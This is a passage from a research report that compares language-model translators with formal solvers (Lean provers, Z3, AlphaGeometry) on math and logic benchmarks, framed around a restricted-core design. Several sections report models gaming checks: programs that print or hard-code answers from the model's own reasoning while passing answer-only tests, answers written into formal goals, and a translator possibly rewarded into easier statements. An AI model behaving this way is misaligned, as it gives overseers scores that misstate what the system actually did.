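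With a single attempt per problem, the judge passed 58.6% of Kimina-Autoformalizer's statements on the original test set, while the experts passed 88.1%. Ospanov and colleagues suspect that more attempts gave the judge more chances to make a mistake. If one approval out of 128 attempts is enough, a judge that wrongly accepts one bad statement in fifty will approve at least one statement 92% of the time for a problem that the translator never gets right.

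Yu and colleagues built a better judge, LeanScorer, which splits a problem into its conditions and its conclusion, compares each with the Lean statement, and rejects the statement if any part is clearly wrong. On translations that people had already marked, 94% of the statements it approved were correct, and it approved 89% of the correct ones. A model asked only for a verdict approved every correct statement, but 27% of its approvals were mistakes. When back-translation required four separate checks to agree, few of its approvals were mistakes, but it rejected half of the correct statements.

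None of these judges proves that a translation is faithful. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) warns that no automated system can confirm a translation with high certainty, partly because one English statement can have several correct formal versions. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) makes a similar point about FormalAlign, a model that scores how well a formal statement matches its source. The scores may save reviewers time, but a high score does not establish that the statement and its source mean the same thing.

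### Ten translators for one geometry solver

It is simpler to change only the translator and keep the solver fixed. Xiao, Song and colleagues (2026) did this for AlphaGeometry in *NL2AGBench*. They chose 48 problems that the AlphaGeometry project had already translated by hand, and had ten language models translate the English versions. Each model received the rules of the formal language and, in the better of two set-ups, 54 worked examples.

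Without further help, Gemini 3.1 produced a statement that ran for 83.3% of the problems, GPT-5.4 for 79.2%, Grok-3 for 62.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 52.1%. The best open model, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, reached 45.8%, and the three smallest open models produced no statements that ran. When people supplied a diagram and then pointed out specific errors, all four leading closed models improved.

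The worked examples helped some models a lot, raising Qwen3 from 12.5% to 45.8% and Gemini 3.1 from 62.5% to 83.3%, so much of the initial failure came from unfamiliar notation, which is easy to fix. Training small models on a few hundred translated problems helped less. Xiao and colleagues report that those models learned to write lines that looked right but often described the wrong figure. They conclude that small models lack the reasoning the task needs, as well as practice with the language. In a restricted-core design, a translator weak enough to be harmless may therefore be too weak even for a language with a modest set of commands.

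The scores are probably higher than the rate of faithful translation, because a statement passes if AlphaGeometry accepts and runs it. When a model placed the right angle of a triangle at the wrong corner and asked for a proof that two other sides were perpendicular, the program stalled and the team recorded a logic error. False statements tend to fail this way, but a true statement of some other theorem would run and count as a success. The team also left out problems that AlphaGeometry needs a long time to solve, so the benchmark doesn't show whether problems that are harder to solve are also harder to translate.

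### Replacing the machine's translation with a correct one

Another way to measure the translator's effect is to bypass it, as the human-written column in the table above does for miniF2F. Kimina-Autoformalizer with Goedel-V2 scored 69.7% on the v2s test set, and Goedel-V2 alone scored 74.2% on correct statements, so a perfect translator would have added 4.5 points. Experts found 91.0% of the translations faithful, so a perfect prover would have added about 21 points. For this pair, on these problems, the solver limited the score far more than the translator did. With Herald in front of the same prover, a perfect translator would have added 24 points, so how much the translator limits the solver depends heavily on which translator a builder starts with.

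Whether the translator or the prover limits the score more also depends on how the problem is worded. On the v2c test set, the same pair scored 61.5%, against 72.5% on human-written statements. Experts judged only 75.4% of Kimina-Autoformalizer's v2c statements faithful. A perfect translator would therefore add 11 points and a perfect prover about 14, so the two limit the score about equally. The underlying mathematics is the same in both versions of the test set, but in v2c the translator had to state questions without being given the answers.

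A stronger translator can get round this difficulty by doing some of the solver's work. Ospanov and colleagues also tried o4-mini, a general reasoning model from OpenAI. Given a problem from the 1960 International Mathematical Olympiad without its answer, o4-mini worked out the answer while translating and wrote it into the formal goal, which made the prover's job much easier. The team counts this as simplification and gives it no credit under strict scoring. This might suit a user who only wants the answer, but in a restricted-core design the reasoning would have moved to the translator, which is the part that models people.

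In an older experiment, *Inter-GPS* (Lu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) tested a system for school geometry questions with diagrams. One program translated the text, another read the diagram, and a symbolic solver with 17 theorems searched for the answer among four choices. On 601 test questions, the system scored 57.5% with the machine's formal description and 78.3% when people supplied the description. The system guessed whenever the solver failed, so the gap between these scores understates the effect on the solver. If every failure ended in a one-in-four guess, the solver answered about 43% of the questions from the machine's description and about 71% from the human one.

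Lu and colleagues tested the text and diagram translations separately by replacing each with a correct description. Correcting the text alone raised the score by only half a point, to 58.0%, while correcting the diagram alone raised it by 17.5 points, to 75.0%. Hand-written rules already translated the textbook English with 97% accuracy, and the main weakness was in reading the diagrams. With both descriptions correct, the solver scored 78.3% using its best search strategy and 75.5% using a random one. The better search therefore added 2.8 points, compared with 20.8 from correcting both descriptions. But search was only one part of the solver, and adding more theorems might have raised the score much more.

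These comparisons assume that the human translation is right, which is not always so. Sixteen of the original miniF2F statements were impossible to prove because of errors in the Lean. In one, a problem that is true in school mathematics became false because Lean's library defines fractional powers of negative numbers in a way that suits advanced mathematics, which makes the cube root of −8 equal to 1 instead of −2. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) describes similar faults in reference answers for textbook exercises. One reference was meant to add up a series of shrinking fractions but adds the same fraction repeatedly, so a correct translation disagrees with it and counts as wrong. Such errors make translators look worse than they are and lower solvers' scores on supposedly perfect statements.

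### Harder problems and worse translations

Yu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether a translator becomes less reliable as problems get harder. They gave the same translators problems from three sources: miniF2F, Gaokao-Formal, which they assembled from 495 proof questions in China's university entrance exams, and the Putnam competition for undergraduates in North America. Their own translator, Mathesis, started from Kimina-Autoformalizer. They trained it further with rewards for statements that compile and match the original, and then with a preference for statements that a prover went on to prove. The table shows the share of problems for which at least one of six attempts compiled and satisfied LeanScorer:

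| Translator | miniF2F | Gaokao-Formal | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 69% | 27% | 9% |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 91% | 49% | 10% |
| Mathesis | 96% | 71% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model | 76% | 57% | 37% |

Every translator gets worse from left to right, and the specialized ones get worse fastest. Kimina-Autoformalizer does much better than DeepSeek-R1 on miniF2F but much worse on Putnam. In terms of the growth rates g and r, Mathesis's success rate is multiplied by 0.74 at the first step and 0.42 at the second. For solver progress to keep adding as much value as before, the requests would have to be worth 1.4 times as much at the first step and 2.4 times as much at the second. For Kimina-Autoformalizer, the required factors are 1.9 and 4.9. Nobody has measured the value of the answers or the size of the steps between the three sets, so these factors show only how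 quickly the required value can rise.

The exact percentages are uncertain because a model did the judging. Judging errors could explain so steep a trend only if LeanScorer is much harsher on advanced material.

Yu and colleagues also tested every combination of four translators (counting two stages of Mathesis separately) and three provers. On the entrance exam problems, replacing Goedel-Prover with the stronger DeepSeek-Prover-V2 raised the number of proofs by 55% with Herald and by 95% with Kimina-Autoformalizer. If a weak translator reduced both provers' results by the same proportion, the two gains would be equal, so Herald, the weaker translator, seems to have lost a larger share of the extra problems that the better prover could solve. But the gain did not keep rising with better translators. The published ratios imply a gain of about 85% with the finished Mathesis translator, slightly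 less than with Kimina-Autoformalizer.

They conclude that a better translator often helps more than a better prover on problems that are hard to formalize. In their data, which upgrade helps more depends on the translator already in place. Starting from Herald and Goedel-Prover, switching the translator to Mathesis adds 86%, while switching to the better prover adds 55%. Starting from Kimina-Autoformalizer and Goedel-Prover, switching to Mathesis adds 49%, while switching the prover adds 95%.

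Success here means proving a statement that the pipeline had accepted, without an expert checking each statement against the original question. Because the final training stage favoured statements that a prover could prove, Mathesis may also have learned to produce slightly easier versions of problems. LeanScorer should catch the worst cases, but it misses some errors.

Research mathematics is harder still. *FormalTCS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 143 theorems from papers at leading theoretical computer science conferences in 2025 and 2026. Five specialists, with help from a language model, prepared an English statement, a Lean statement and a complete Lean proof for each. The proofs average almost 1,900 lines. Many of the theorems depend on definitions introduced in the same paper, so a translator has to write those definitions in Lean before it can state the theorem.

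The team tested each stage with human-prepared input, so that an error at one stage could not affect the next. Given the English theorem, the best model, Claude Opus 5, produced a correct Lean statement 11.2% of the time. Given the correct Lean statement, it proved 28.7% of the theorems within eight attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 10.5% and 26.6%. If success at one stage were independent of success at the other, Claude Opus 5 would complete about 3% of the theorems from English to proof, or about five of the 143. A perfect translator would raise that to 28.7%, but a perfect prover only to 11.2%. In this calculation the translator limits the result more than the prover does, whereas the opposite was true for the best pair on v2s.

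The two scores rest on different tests, however. Wang and colleagues count a Lean statement as correct only if an automatic search can prove that it implies the reference statement and that the reference implies it. The search may fail on equivalent statements, especially if their definitions are constructed differently, so the 11.2% is probably too low. The order of the two bottlenecks would reverse only if the test missed more than 60% of the faithful statements. Such a high miss rate would make it a poor test, but it is not impossible with definitions this elaborate.

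Models that scored higher on proving also tended to score higher on translation. Between the smallest and largest versions of GPT-5.6, proving rose from 14.0% to 26.6% and translation from 2.8% to 10.5%. On this evidence, a developer can improve translation of research mathematics by using a more capable general model, the kind of model the restricted-core design tries not to depend on. The models did far better in English. The best of them scored 67.4 out of 100 when asked to expand a one-sentence summary into a full theorem in ordinary mathematical prose. A model graded this task, so the score is not directly comparable with the others, but it suggests that the models understood much of the mathematics they failed to write in Lean.

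### Plain language and the choice of formal language

A problem can be hard to translate even if it involves no difficult mathematics. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Hypothesis to Premises*, had GPT-4 translate logic problems from five collections and passed the results to solvers. The solvers' answers were right for 91% of the problems in ProntoQA and 96% in LogicalDeduction, two collections whose problems follow fixed sentence patterns. The figure was 74% on FOLIO, whose problems use more varied English, and 43% on questions from the law school admission test. The order was the same with DeepSeek-V3.

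Li and colleagues use the solver's answers to judge the quality of the translation. Lucky answers inflate that measure, and the collections also differ in their logic and solver. Still, a good solver should find the law school questions easy once they are stated properly, so much of the loss probably comes from conditions that the text implies but doesn't state. Many requests from ordinary users would look more like those questions than like the templates.

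Small translation errors can cause a failure. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) mentions a translator that writes `like` in one premise and `likes` in another, which the solver treats as two unrelated relations. Other translators drop "for all" or add a premise that isn't in the problem.

The formal language matters as well as the translator. In *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 translate the same problems into three languages, each with its own solver. On LogicalDeduction, a set of ordering puzzles, the system scored 42% with first-order logic, the standard language of "for all" and "there exists", and 90% with a language designed for combinations of yes-or-no constraints. Most of the difference came from translations that failed to run. Only 32% of the first-order translations ran, compared with 94% of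 the constraint translations, and the solvers were usually right about those that did. On ProofWriter, a set of problems about chains of rules, first-order logic did better, scoring 95.5% against 63.8% for the constraint language.

In one experiment, GPT-4 picked a language for each problem before translation. The system scored 96% on a mixture of three collections, compared with 80% for the best single language. Changing the language also changes the solver, so this experiment cannot separate the translator's contribution from the solver's. It does show that choosing a language for each problem can raise the success rate without a stronger translator.

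## Experiments that compare a model with a solver to the same model alone

The experiments above kept both parts of the pair and varied their quality. They leave open whether the pair does better than the translator alone. A model that can state a problem exactly may understand it well enough to solve it, and then the formal statement is only one more place to make a mistake. If a is the share of requests that the model answers correctly by itself, the pair wins only when

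t × s > a

Most of the tests use scheduling problems and logic puzzles, which existing solvers handle easily once they are stated correctly. Since s is close to 1, the result depends mainly on whether the model translates problems correctly more often than it solves them alone.

### Scheduling with and without a solver

Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, made this comparison with six language models. Four were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B, o3-mini and GPT-5), and two were not (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B). The models had to find a meeting time for several people, plan a trip between cities using only direct flights, meet as many friends as possible in one day in San Francisco, and solve zebra puzzles, in which clues determine who lives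 in which house and keeps which pet. There were 100 problems of each kind.

Each model tried every problem in three ways. It answered directly, wrote a Python program to find the answer, and wrote a list of constraints for Z3, a widely used solver that looks for values satisfying all of them. If a program crashed or found no plan, the model had up to five chances to revise it. The team counts both Python and Z3 as translation, but only Z3 fits the two-part design, because in Python the model also has to write the search procedure.

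Direct answers beat translation in 12 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and task, and in 4 of 8 for the other two models. That makes 16 of 24, although the abstract gives 15. Direct answers were consistently better on trip planning, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did better on meeting planning by translating. Models that were good at solving were usually good at translating too. The exception was the weakest, Qwen2.5, which scored higher with a solver than alone.

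Python beat Z3 in 15 of the 24 combinations, even though Z3 does the search for the model. Amonkar and colleagues point out that models see far more Python in training. Some of the loss from translation therefore comes from unfamiliar notation, as it did for the models that translated geometry problems. The prompts gave an example of the output format but no worked translation, so the comparison probably understates what these models could do with a solver.

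### Longer problems and wrong constraints

In the experiment, the accuracy of translation fell steeply as problems grew, as did that of direct answering. With Python and revision, translation was less than half as accurate on the fifth of problems with the most constraints as on the fifth with the fewest, in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. This count excludes calendar scheduling, the easiest task. Translation ought to cope better than direct answering as problems grow. Ten unknowns with ten possible values each have 10 billion combinations, but a translator only has to list the unknowns, the values and the rules that connect them.

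A small chance of error in each constraint would produce such a decline, as in the hospital roster example. In Python, some of the decline could also come from faulty search procedures, which a real solver would avoid.

The team examined 80 programs by Qwen3 and GPT-5 to find out what went wrong. Most semantic errors were wrongly stated constraints, which made up 95% of Qwen3's. In one case the model treated a start time as an end time, and in another it ended a meeting window at 16:00 instead of 18:00. Missing constraints were much less common in this count, although the paper's conclusion lists them with faulty logic as a main cause.

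Revision removed most crashes and many cases where a program found no plan. It could not correct wrong plans, because they produce no error message.

### Solving work inside the translator

The reasoning models often worked out the answer before they wrote the program meant to find it. On one trip-planning problem, DeepSeek-R1 chose the whole itinerary in its reasoning and then wrote a program that only printed it.

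A follow-up paper, *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), measures how common this is. The team collected 2,000 programs, and the reasoning that preceded them, from three newer models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B. They left out Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini because the companies release at most a summary of those models' reasoning. The tasks were calendar scheduling, meeting planning, zebra puzzles and BlocksWorld, a planning problem about rearranging stacks of blocks. Each model wrote either Python or a formal description for a solver, which was Z3 for the first three tasks and a planner for BlocksWorld.

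Another language model labelled each paragraph of the working as solving or not solving. A paragraph counted as solving if it assigned, tested or ruled out values for the unknowns. The labels matched a person's in 103 of 110 paragraphs. The models did some solving in 85% of cases, and in 77% the solving paragraphs alone contained a complete answer. Solving took up 24% of the text in the working. The translator was repeating the search meant for the solver. On meeting planning, it did more of this as the problems grew, from about 3,900 tokens per problem for the smallest third to about 11,000 for the largest third, while accuracy fell from 70% to 51%.

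Most of this effort was wasted. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) took some or all of the answer from the model's working. Of these, 47 printed an answer they had not computed, 88 fixed part of the answer in advance, and 28 set up the search to return the answer the model had already found. The remaining programs computed the answer afresh, and where their answers could be compared with those in the working, they matched 88% of the time.

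When the answer in the model's working was wrong, all 19 programs that printed it were also wrong, as were 12 of the 13 that hard-coded part of it. Of the 84 programs that searched independently, 32% found the correct answer, but 37 returned the same wrong answer as the working, probably because the model had misread the problem before it started either the working or the program.

Tests that check only the final answer cannot detect that a program copied a correct answer from the model's working. All 26 programs that did so passed. Some of the success credited to a model with a solver therefore comes from the model alone. A published score of this kind can hide the fact that the translator does most of the reasoning, which would defeat the purpose of a restricted-core design.

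### Hiding the numbers from the translator

Amonkar and colleagues tried three ways of stopping the translator from solving. Warnings in the prompt cut the solving by about a quarter and left accuracy unchanged. Giving a model five problems at once cut it by 62% per problem but lowered accuracy by about six points. Hiding the details of the problem was the most effective method.

Suppose a friend will be in Chinatown from 1:15 to 2:30 and the user wants to spend at least 60 minutes with her. In the rewritten problem, Person1 will be at L1 from T1 to T2 and the meeting must last at least D1. The program receives the actual names, places and times only when it runs. The model can still write that the meeting must start no earlier than T1 and end no later than T2, but it cannot work out whom to visit first. Because the team shuffled the numbering, it also cannot assume that T1 is earlier than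 T2.

The experiments used Qwen3.8 and GPT-OSS on calendar scheduling and meeting planning, in both Python and Z3. The number of tokens used for solving fell by 97%, from 2,820 per problem to 78. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points (95% interval: a loss of half a point to a gain of almost six), so the best reading is that it did not fall.

If the models had needed to find the answer to state the problem correctly, hiding the values should have lowered their accuracy. The result suggests that they solve out of habit, and that writing down a problem's structure is a separate task from finding its solution. The original programs also support this, because among attempts at the same problem, those with more solving in the working were no more likely to be correct. Amonkar and colleagues suggested in the earlier study that the habit comes from training, which rewards models for reaching answers.

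There are reasons to be careful with this result. Wrong times were typical errors in the earlier study, but here the team's software filled in the times, so the models didn't have to copy them from the text. Fewer copying errors could have masked some harm from the loss of solving. The two tasks are also unusually easy to split into structure and values. Every calendar problem has the same kinds of constraint, and only the people and times change. A mathematical conjecture has no such values to hide, since its content is all structure.

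The result shows that a capable reasoning model can translate a particular problem without solving it, but not that a weaker model could do the same. Qwen3.8 wrote 54% more per problem when it could not see the values. In the longest examples the team read, the extra text was about making the program handle values the model had not seen, which is difficult programming even if it isn't search.

None of the models in the follow-up answered directly, so the follow-up does not change the count of 16 out of 24 for models from 2026.

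### Weaker models and harder searches

A solver should help most when the model's own search fails. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, tested this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that predates reasoning models. In the solver condition it wrote its translations either in Prolog, a programming language for logic, or in Python with a library that solves equations or constraints. The table shows the better of the available results:

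| Problems | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with a solver |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic, working back from the answer | 90.3% | 87.8% |
| School arithmetic with very large numbers | 69.1% | 78.0% |
| Easy zebra puzzles | 77.9% | 96.8% |
| Hard zebra puzzles | 8.9% | 62.1% |
| Linking known facts to a conclusion | 81.8% | 27.4% |

The solver helps most on hard zebra puzzles. With five houses and five features, such as colour, pet and drink, there are 120⁵, or about 25 billion, possible arrangements. People and solvers search these by guessing a value, working out what follows, and backtracking when they reach a contradiction. He and Wang observed that GPT-4o tended instead to apply rules in sequence without backtracking, and that this failed as puzzles grew. The solver did not help where the search was short and much of the meaning was implicit. In the last row, the facts rely on ordinary knowledge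 that is hard to put into Prolog.

That last comparison is harsher than the others because GPT-4o had no worked example of a translation. On zebra puzzles, one example that translated a problem sentence by sentence raised GPT-4o's average score with Python from 38.1% to 71.7%. The solver was the same, so the whole gain came from better translation.

The clearest success for a weak translator in these experiments came from CodeLlama-13B, a Python-specialized model much smaller than GPT-4o. With an ordinary solver, it averaged 35.2% on zebra puzzles, while the much stronger GPT-4o averaged 28.2% alone. On the hard puzzles, the scores were 20.0% and 8.9%. But GPT-4o with the same solver scored 71.7%, about twice CodeLlama's score. Only a better translator could have improved CodeLlama's results, because the solver already handled every correctly translated puzzle.

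Amonkar and colleagues later took zebra puzzles from the same collection and found that reasoning models mostly did at least as well without translation. Better models had raised *a* enough to remove the solver's lead over direct answering on these puzzles, though larger puzzles might restore it.

### Translators small enough for a laptop

If the translator has to be too weak to be dangerous, the most relevant evidence comes from small models. In *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, Ramírez and Alvarez (2026) ran three models of roughly 4 billion parameters on one laptop. Each problem was to find the order of a few items from clues such as "the red book is to the left of the blue one". The clues compared single items in the simplest version and ordered whole groups in another. A third set of puzzles came from BIG-Bench Hard, a public benchmark. The solver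 tried every possible order, at most 5,040 for seven items.

Before the solver ran, one version of the system checked each formal constraint against the sentence it came from. A program, not a model, then corrected certain errors, such as a comparison written the wrong way round. The table compares direct answers, unchecked translations, and translations after checking and repair:

| Model and problems | Model alone | Solver, unchecked | Solver, checked and repaired |
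|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, single items | 67.5% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, groups | 85.0% | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, public puzzles | 31.7% | 27.5% | 93.3% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B, single items | 37.5% | 37.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B, groups | 40.8% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B, public puzzles | 35.0% | 10.8% | 37.5% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, groups | 18.3% | 0.8% | 4.2% |

Without checking, the solver helped in only one of these seven cases, Gemma on groups, and it usually made the models worse. On the public puzzles, the solver answered all 120 problems when it received correct constraints, so every failure on those puzzles in the last two columns came from a step before the solver. With repair, Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, reached 93.3%. Its accuracy barely changed between puzzles with three items and those with seven, as expected from a good translator paired with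 a reliable solver. The accuracy of its direct answers fell from 65% to 2.5% over the same range.

Two features of the experiment weaken that conclusion. Models that answered directly had only 128 tokens for the answer and any working, while translations could run to 1,024 or more. A reasoning model with more room to work would have been a stronger baseline. Ramírez and Alvarez also limited the test to puzzles that a rule-based program could convert into correct constraints, so the repair program could correct much of what the model got wrong. No program can yet do this for an ordinary email. Even so, Gemma with repair barely outperformed Gemma alone on the public puzzles, and Phi failed on groups, so the method also depends on the model's initial output.

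Training can replace some of that checking. In *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning*, Thatikonda, Han and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 3 to 4 billion parameters to translate logic problems for Prover9, an automatic theorem prover. Most of the training data came from 15,000 problems in ProofWriter, the collection about chains of rules. GPT-4o had translated these problems, and Prover9 had checked the translations for valid syntax. On new ProofWriter problems, the models' accuracy with the solver rose from 26–69% to 93–98%, similar to the 95.5% that GPT-4 reached on ProofWriter in the experiments on choosing a formal language.

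On FOLIO, whose English is more varied, the same models reached only 30% to 40% after training, and more than a third of their translations did not run. GPT-4 had scored 74% on FOLIO in the comparison of logic collections. The small models also improved on two collections that made up little or none of their training data. Qwen3-4B went from 1.2% to 51.6% on ProntoQA, which uses fixed sentence patterns and invented words. Small translators can thus learn a narrow style of request very well and transfer some of that skill to similar styles, but they still translate ordinary prose poorly. Thatikonda and colleagues did not test the models without a solver.

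### A solver that no model can match

In every experiment so far in this section, the solver was an ordinary program that could solve the problem if the model translated it correctly. A superhuman solver would therefore have produced almost the same scores. These experiments measure how well models translate and how well they solve problems within their own reach, but they cannot measure the gain from a far stronger solver.

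A superhuman solver matters most on requests that the general model can almost never answer alone. Suppose the model answers 1% of these alone and translates 20% faithfully, and the solver succeeds on 90% of the faithful statements. Together they answer 18%, which is far below what the solver could achieve with better translations but eighteen times the model's own rate. GPT-4o was in a similar position on hard zebra puzzles, though with an ordinary solver. Direct answering did better in the scheduling tests because the models could already do much of the work alone.

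The failure to state many constraints without a mistake does carry over to other solvers. Writing a closing time as 16:00 instead of 18:00 does the same damage with any solver. But scheduling problems put the translator at a disadvantage, because those that need more search also have more constraints to state. None of these tests includes a problem like Goldbach's conjecture, which has a short statement but requires a very deep search.

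Direct answers are also easy to check in these tests. Anyone can confirm that a proposed meeting time suits everybody, so a solver's guarantee adds little. The guarantee is more valuable for a theorem or a claim that no schedule exists, where a wrong answer may look as convincing as a right one. A general agent could call Z3 in those cases and answer directly in the rest, which makes it a stronger alternative than either method in the tables.

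### Good proofs in English, failed proofs in Lean

Graduate algebra is a better test of a demanding search. *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 problems at the level of honours and graduate courses, called FATE-H, and 100 at or above the level of doctoral qualifying exams, called FATE-X. PhD students and postdocs in algebra, given an average of half an hour per problem, solved 73% of the FATE-H problems and 21% of the FATE-X problems they received.

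People wrote all the Lean statements, so the models only had to prove them. Most of them first worked out a proof in English and then wrote it in Lean. Experts graded the English proofs from one attempt, and Lean checked up to 64 attempts at the formal proof:

| Model | FATE-H, English | FATE-H, Lean | FATE-X, English | FATE-X, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 48% | 2% | 8% | 0% |
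| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 39% | 3% | 9% | 0% |
| Kimina-Prover | 35% | 2% | 3% | 0% |

No other model did better in Lean. The experts looked at the 71 cases in which DeepSeek-R1's English proof for FATE-H was correct. In 70 of them, the Lean version cited library theorems that don't exist or used real ones wrongly, and in 70 it misused the Lean language. The Lean proof never departed from the English argument. DeepSeek-R1 knew how to prove these theorems but could not write the proofs in a form that Lean would accept.

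Jiang and colleagues call translation into formal language the main bottleneck, but they mean the translation of proofs, which is the solver's work in a restricted-core design. FATE therefore does not test whether translators can state graduate problems faithfully. With solvers that prove 3% of FATE-H, even a perfect translator could not bring the whole system above 3%, so the solver was the limiting part. *M2F* (2026), which describes a system that converts whole textbooks into Lean, uses FATE-H to test its proving stage because the statements are already formalized.

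Writing those statements took a lot of skilled work. Five Lean specialists held five workshops of more than five hours each, and two reviewers then each spent over 20 hours on corrections. If all five specialists attended every workshop, the total is about 50 minutes of work per statement. In FATE-X, 38% of the problems also needed definitions that Lean's library lacked, an average of 2.4 each. Many of the research theorems in FormalTCS needed such definitions too.

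The English results are more relevant to the choice between a specialized solver and a general model. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 started from the same base model, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which was trained further on Lean, was correct in English on 39% of FATE-H, against 71% for DeepSeek-R1. Jiang and colleagues think the specialist had become worse at finding and repairing flaws in its own arguments. They recommend using one model to reason in natural language and a second to translate its proofs into Lean. This would be nearly the reverse of a restricted-core design, because the strongest reasoning would take place in ordinary language and the formal part would only record and check it. However, the evidence comes from one pair of models, and neither is human-blind, because both learned from ordinary text first.

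The Lean scores are from mid-2025 and are out of date as a measure of what AI can do. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) still cites 3% and 0% for popular open-source provers. Claude Opus 5's proofs of more than a quarter of the FormalTCS theorems suggest that general models have improved since mid-2025. By October 2026 researchers were using FATE-H to test general agents. In *Lean Finder V2* (2026), Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, tries to prove the problems with different tools for searching Lean's library. The agent runs on Sonnet 5 and may spend at most $1 on each problem. A full run of 100 problems cost between $90 and $98, so the agent must have spent at least 50 cents on about four-fifths of the problems or more. The $1 limit probably decided many of the outcomes.

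## What happened to systems built with a separate solver

In the experiments above, researchers used easily available models and picked problems to suit the test. Google DeepMind and its competitors have built much stronger systems to win medals and settle open problems. Their results are less controlled, but they cover harder mathematics and show how the role of the separate solver changed between 2024 and late October 2026.

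### AlphaGeometry before and after a wider language

Google DeepMind changed both the formal language and the solver between the first AlphaGeometry and AlphaGeometry2, and reported results for both on the same problems. These were the 45 geometry problems set at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) from 2000 to 2024, which Chervonyi and colleagues count as 50 because their formal version splits some in two. People wrote the formal versions, so this comparison is about the language and the solver, not the translator.

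| | First AlphaGeometry | AlphaGeometry2 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the language can express | 33 of 50 (66%) | 44 of 50 (88%) |
| Problems solved | 27 of 50 (54%) | 42 of 50 (84%) |
| Expressible problems solved | 82% | 95% |

The solving rate is coverage multiplied by the success rate on expressible problems, so the improvement splits into two factors. Coverage grew by a factor of 1.33 and success on expressible problems by 1.17, for an overall factor of 1.56. On a log scale, the wider language accounts for ln(88/66) / ln(84/54), or about 65% of the gain. If the old solver had kept its 82% success rate in the new language, it would have solved 72% of all problems. The new solver with the old language would have solved 63%.

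A second count in the same paper gives a similar result. Five of the 15 newly solved problems were among the 30 that the first version's language could already express, where the number solved rose from 25 to 30. The other ten were among the remaining 20 problems, most of which the old language could not express.

About two thirds of the gain came on problems that the old language could not express, but the new language alone does not account for all of that, because the old solver could not have kept its success rate on those problems. Many of them involve moving points, and the first version's training data contained no theorems of that kind. Others define a point by three or more conditions at once, so adding one point after another cannot produce the figure that AlphaGeometry needs to work from. The team wrote a program that searches for coordinates and found figures for 43 of the 44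 expressible problems. It also rebuilt the deduction engine, which now takes 3.4 seconds on a set of hard problems where the old one took almost 20 minutes. With the first version's search set-up, AlphaGeometry2 solved 38 problems instead of 42.

A better solver alone could not have solved those problems. People had to extend the language, and they would have to extend it again to cover the six that AlphaGeometry2 cannot express.

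### Eleven problems that Gemini could not translate

The figure for the translator comes from a separate test in the same paper, in which Gemini correctly formalized 33 of the 44 expressible problems and made almost no mistakes on the easier ones. A fully automatic system could therefore have solved at most 33 of the full 50 problems, or 66%, compared with the 84% that AlphaGeometry2 solved with human translations. If the solver's two failures were unrelated to Gemini's eleven, the automatic system would have solved about 63%.

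At that point the translator clearly limited the system more than the solver did. A perfect solver would have let the automatic system solve one or two more problems, and a perfect translator about ten more. The reverse might be true on harder geometry. Chervonyi and colleagues also tested AlphaGeometry2 on 30 problems from the difficult end of the lists from which the IMO chooses, all expressible in the new language, and it solved 20. That 67% success rate is below Gemini's 75% in translating the IMO problems, so the solver would be the weaker part if Gemini translated the harder set equally well, though it probably would not, given where its mistakes fell.

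The team deliberately chose a general model, Gemini, because formalizing takes problem-solving skill and they saw general models beginning to show it. Translation has improved since then. In the ten-model comparison on AlphaGeometry problems, Gemini 3.1 wrote statements that ran for 83% of the problems, though a statement can run without being faithful to the original problem.

In the narrow field of geometry, general knowledge from human writing did not measurably improve the solver. Chervonyi and colleagues rewrote AlphaGeometry2's training data in English and trained a model of the same size on it, and the model solved as many IMO problems as before. They also took a Gemini model with 3.3 billion parameters, already trained on public mathematical text, and trained it further on the geometry data. It did no better than a model of the same size trained only on the geometry data. The two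 kinds of model did suggest slightly different constructions, though, and a search that combined them solved more problems, so the best results came from a system that included a model trained on human writing.

Two general models, OpenAI's o1 and a version of Gemini that reasons at length before it answers, solved none of the 50 problems. In early 2025, anyone who wanted a machine to solve olympiad geometry needed a separate solver, as well as a person or a fallible model to write the formal statements.

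### AlphaProof and its 80 million translations

AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, proves statements in Lean. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an agent modelled on AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition, after several days of computing. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

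AlphaProof used an automatic translator only for training. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the team trained a version of Gemini to translate mathematical problems into Lean, starting with about a million problems in ordinary language. Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025) puts the number of formal statements at 80 million. If both figures describe the same training, each problem produced about 80 formal versions on average. For the contest, people translated the six problems by hand.

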